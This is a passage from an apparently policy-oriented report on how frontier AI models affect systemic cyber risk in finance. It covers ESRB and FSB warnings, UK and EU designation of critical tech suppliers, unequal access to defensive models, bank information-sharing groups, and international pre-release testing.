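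The Bank expects more outages in all three scenarios, because firms will have to install more patches and will make more mistakes. The security company Palo Alto Networks usually reports fewer than five numbered vulnerabilities a month, but in May it reported 26, most of them found by AI models scanning its code. If many suppliers report a similar surge in the same month, banks could disrupt each other's services while patching, even without an attack.

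The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), dated 25 June, describes models as already able to carry out fully automated attacks on complex systems, and predicts that the benefits for defenders will arrive gradually over the next few years. The Bank was more cautious about what the tests up to that summer had proved, but the two largely agree on the remedy. The ESRB argues that individual firms can't protect themselves from flaws in software they all share, so AI developers, software makers and authorities have to act together.

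In one of the ESRB's hypothetical scenarios, criminals attack small banks and crypto companies one at a time. One bank fails and several crypto companies go bankrupt, but the wider system keeps running while people gradually lose trust in its weaker members. This seems more likely than a dozen banks stopping operations on the same night, since it requires only ordinary criminals and weak defences, as in the Mexican case.

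### What Bailey asked of the G20

Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in August, shortly before the G20 met in Asheville, North Carolina. He warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across the financial system (Bailey, 2026, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*).

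The chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) asked governments to prioritise the "safe and responsible" release and use of models. He complained that many jurisdictions have no protocols for managing the development and release of advanced models, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reports that he also argued that differences in national laws, defences and recovery plans could let an incident in one country do damage in another.

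*Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Bailey asking financial firms to be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal". This means reinstalling everything, including the operating system, on empty machines in case the intruder has left something behind. Bailey also wants firms to prepare for failures at several companies at once.

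Rebuilding this way could take days, so the Bank of England is considering whether some critical services also need a stand-in facility. For the mortgage bank, that might be a separate, simple system that holds yesterday's balances and allows small card payments while engineers rebuild the main one. It would have to share as little software as possible with the original, or the same flaw could disable both.

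The requests to governments are much harder to put into practice. "Appropriate steps" could mean anything from talking to a developer to requiring a licence. The FSB brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, none of which regulates AI developers as such. In its press release, the FSB (2026) promised only to look at what it could do within its mandate and expertise. The letter's effect therefore depends on finance ministers persuading colleagues responsible for technology and security.

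Other groups had started work before the letter. In May, the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors promised to share more information and to map the cyber risks of AI models, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. In June, the FSB proposed twelve sound practices for financial firms that use AI, including one on cyber risk with early lessons from frontier models. The G7's Cyber Expert Group, which the Bank of England and the US Treasury co-chair, planned in July to expand its AI work significantly. The Basel Committee published a 2026 report on the range of practices in managing technology risk. These projects mostly concern what financial firms and their supervisors do, and only governments can do much about how developers release models.

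### Powers over critical suppliers

On 13 July the UK Treasury designated its first critical third parties, three years after Parliament created the power to do so. It chose companies belonging to Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The FCA's *Critical third parties* explains that the Treasury generally follows the regulators' recommendations but can designate a company without one. A company qualifies if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it.

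The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA now jointly oversee the four companies. According to Tech Monitor, the companies' new duties include resilience tests and regular self-assessments. The regulators can publicly censure a company or restrict its services to financial firms, but they can't fine it. The power to restrict services is their strongest, but it is awkward to use because suddenly banning banks from Amazon's cloud would cause the kind of disruption the regime is supposed to prevent.

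The EU acted earlier and more widely. In November 2025 its three financial authorities named 19 critical providers under DORA, as Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reported. The list extends well beyond the big cloud companies to include Bloomberg, the telecoms company Orange and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. The authorities can inspect these companies, recommend changes and impose daily penalties on one that withholds information. If a company rejects a recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using its service.

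Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was among the first companies designated in the UK or the EU, but either could qualify later if enough banks came to rely on its models. According to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026), the British rules apply to the systemic services a company supplies to the financial sector. A regulator could therefore ask Anthropic how it would restore Claude for banks after an outage, but couldn't use these rules to stop criminals attacking banks with Claude or to delay a new model. In the EU, the AI Office has that job under the AI Act, and the ESRB sees enforcing the Act as one way to address some of its concerns.

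The rules are also a poor fit for software makers. In December 2026 Risk.net reported a call for action on poor patching by large technology companies. British regulators can ask Microsoft how quickly it fixes the cloud services that make it critical, but they probably have much less say over software that banks install on their own machines. Bailey told Parliament's Treasury Committee in July that suppliers too small for designation also need attention, because some serve several industries. These suppliers are the most likely to cause the Bank's middle scenario.

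Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will cover more of them. It applies in full from December 2027 and requires companies that sell hardware and software in the EU to meet security standards and deal with vulnerabilities during a product's life. It largely exempts people who write free software without making money from it, but a company that sold the mortgage bank a product containing the payslip library would be responsible for the library too. The Act addresses poor patching better than designation does, because it covers the software itself, regardless of how many banks use it.

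### Who gets the strongest defensive models

Unequal access to AI models can add to the shared risk, because an attacker may enter the system through its weakest member. The ESRB describes gaps between large and small firms and between countries.

Software licences, specialist staff and dealing with regulators bring costs that don't shrink with a bank's size. If a basic security team costs £2 million a year, it takes 0.1% of the income of a bank that earns £2 billion, but 10% of the income of one that earns £20 million. The Bank of England notes that smaller firms may have simpler systems, since they buy more of their software, but find it harder to install their suppliers' fixes quickly. It therefore supports shared defences and has welcomed a plan by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, for a national system that uses AI to defend at machine speed.

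Access to the strongest models depends on an institution's nationality as well as its size. According to the ESRB, American institutions got most of the early access. Crisanto and colleagues list 14 of the countries that Anthropic added to Project Glasswing in June, including seven of the EU's 27 members. Ten days later, the US export order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models for everyone. The EU has few domestic alternatives, as Mistral is the only prominent developer based there. Adrian and colleagues also worry that poorer countries could fall further behind as the best defensive tools remain concentrated elsewhere.

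In June an official at APRA, Australia's prudential supervisor, gave a speech that Crisanto and colleagues summarise as a warning of "sovereign access risks". A foreign government's decision about an AI company could stop an Australian bank's important work even if the bank, the company and the model were working properly. The speech came twelve days after the US order showed how this could happen.

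How much losing access to a model would disrupt a bank depends on what the bank uses it for. If the mortgage bank used the model only to search its code for flaws, it could probably manage without it for a week. If the model also sorted fraud alerts or answered customers, the bank would need people or another model to take over the same day. A downloadable model would make a useful backup, since no foreign government can switch off a copy on the bank's own machines. But the best downloadable models are Chinese, and American regulators are already asking banks whether they use Chinese models.

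A bank that finds a flaw in the payslip library pays for the search, while thousands of other users share the benefit. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that firms may therefore search and disclose too little, and recommend coordinated scanning. Wider access to strong models would help by adding searchers, provided that a body such as Gold Eagle removed the duplicate reports. The ESRB adds that giving access only to selected countries or types of institution would divide the EU's single market in finance. It asks for measures to secure "adequate and proportionate" access for the EU and its members.

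Supporters of narrow access point out that each new user adds an account that attackers could steal. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that some restriction was "an important component" of managing the risk, though he also called for more international cooperation. A developer can also protect many banks by giving the model to one organisation they all depend on. Crisanto and colleagues report that Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, was among those with Mythos access. A small bank might gain more from Swift's repairs than from using the model, especially if the bank runs software it isn't allowed to change.

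The narrow approach is reasonable for small banks that write little code, provided their suppliers have access and pass on the fixes. It is much harder to defend for foreign payment systems and large foreign banks with millions of lines of their own code. Kimi's release has also weakened the argument for secrecy around models as strong as Mythos 5, because criminals can now get a model that strong without stealing a login. The argument still applies to stronger models such as GPT-6 Cyber.

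### What banks tell each other

A bank without the strongest model can still learn from those that have it. Several countries have set up groups for this, but the groups share different things.

| Group | Who takes part | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| UK: CMORG | Financial firms, regulators, Treasury, National Cyber Security Centre | Good practice, including guidance open to everyone |
| Singapore: task force | Monetary Authority of Singapore and the local banking association | Uses of AI in cyber defence; ways to detect and stop AI-enabled attacks |
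| Hong Kong: Task Force on AI-Driven Cyber Risks | Public and private experts | Threat intelligence |
| Japan: working group | Financial and technology firms, government agencies, central bank | A common understanding of the threats |
| EU: incident coordination framework | Financial authorities | Information during a major cross-border incident |
| FS-ISAC | Member financial firms in many countries | Threat intelligence and warnings |

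Threat intelligence is information about particular attackers and their methods, and it loses value quickly. If a bank in Singapore notices at 9 am that somebody is sending it doctored payslips, a mortgage bank elsewhere needs to know within hours what the files look like and which addresses they come from. General guidance, such as CMORG's, would not help that morning, although it might have helped the mortgage bank prepare an emergency procedure months earlier.

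FS-ISAC, a non-profit run by and for financial firms, could pass a warning from a bank in one country to a bank in another the same day if both were members and the first chose to report. A national task force would probably have to go through the authorities in both countries. The EU's framework connects authorities across borders, but a bank learns only what its own authority decides to pass on.

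Banks have reason to keep quiet about a break-in, because admitting to one may bring questions from their supervisor, lawsuits from customers and bad publicity. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest better legal protection for those who share information, secure channels for sharing it, and a common vocabulary so that one firm's computers can use another's warning without manual translation. They also acknowledge that geopolitics limits what countries will tell each other about threats.

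Details of an unpatched flaw are more dangerous to share than signs of an attack, because anyone who obtains the details can start attacking. But the mortgage bank doesn't always need them. The group could protect its members by telling them to switch off payslip uploads until Thursday, without explaining how to build the malicious scan. This message would still hint to attackers where to look, so the group would have to act quickly after sending it.

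A list of the groups is easier to find than evidence of how well they work. The most useful figure would be the time between the first bank noticing an attack and the others receiving a usable warning. Authorities could publish the average without naming the victims.

### Testing before release

In a speech in London on 14 July, Bailey called for stronger international coordination on testing frontier models before developers release them. Crisanto and colleagues report that he also wanted more cooperation on recovery. This is sensible because a model released in California can help someone attack a bank in Frankfurt the same day. Joint testing could also spare developers from repeating similar work for several governments.

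Few governments can take part on equal terms. Britain's AI Security Institute lacks legal powers, and the EU's AI Office lacks skilled testers. The European Commission plans to set up its own evaluation capacity, covering cyber security, in 2027. The United States has the leading companies and most of the leverage, but its benchmark is classified, and developers may be unable to share unreleased models with foreign governments under its framework.

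Classifying tests of frontier AI models' cyber capabilities is hard to avoid, because a good test may use secret knowledge of how to break into networks, and its results may show what a country's own spies can do. The ESRB says governments increasingly treat these models as a national security matter. An ally might accept a short statement that a model had passed, but a central bank preparing its payment system would want to know which defences had failed.

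The pace of model releases is another obstacle. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only 50 days after GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Crisanto and colleagues. If three countries each took 30 days to test a model, one after another, a newer model would probably be released before the 90 days were up. To keep up, they would have to test at the same time or accept each other's results. Bank supervisors already do something similar for international banks. The home country's supervisor leads, and foreign supervisors join a group called a college. But those supervisors work from broadly common standards, and no such standards exist for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

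China is the hardest country to coordinate with. It belongs to the G20 and the FSB, so Bailey's letter reached its officials too, but it is outside the G7 and the Western intelligence alliances that already share cyber secrets. A testing agreement would cover Kimi's successors only if China joined, and each side would then have to show its rival something about models it regards as strategic assets.

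Aldasoro and colleagues more modestly suggest encouraging operators of critical financial systems to help test new models before release. A payment operator, for example, could spend two weeks using an unreleased model to attack a copy of its own network, then fix the weaknesses it found. This would not require a treaty or another country's secrets, but a foreign operator would still need permission from the developer and perhaps from the US government.
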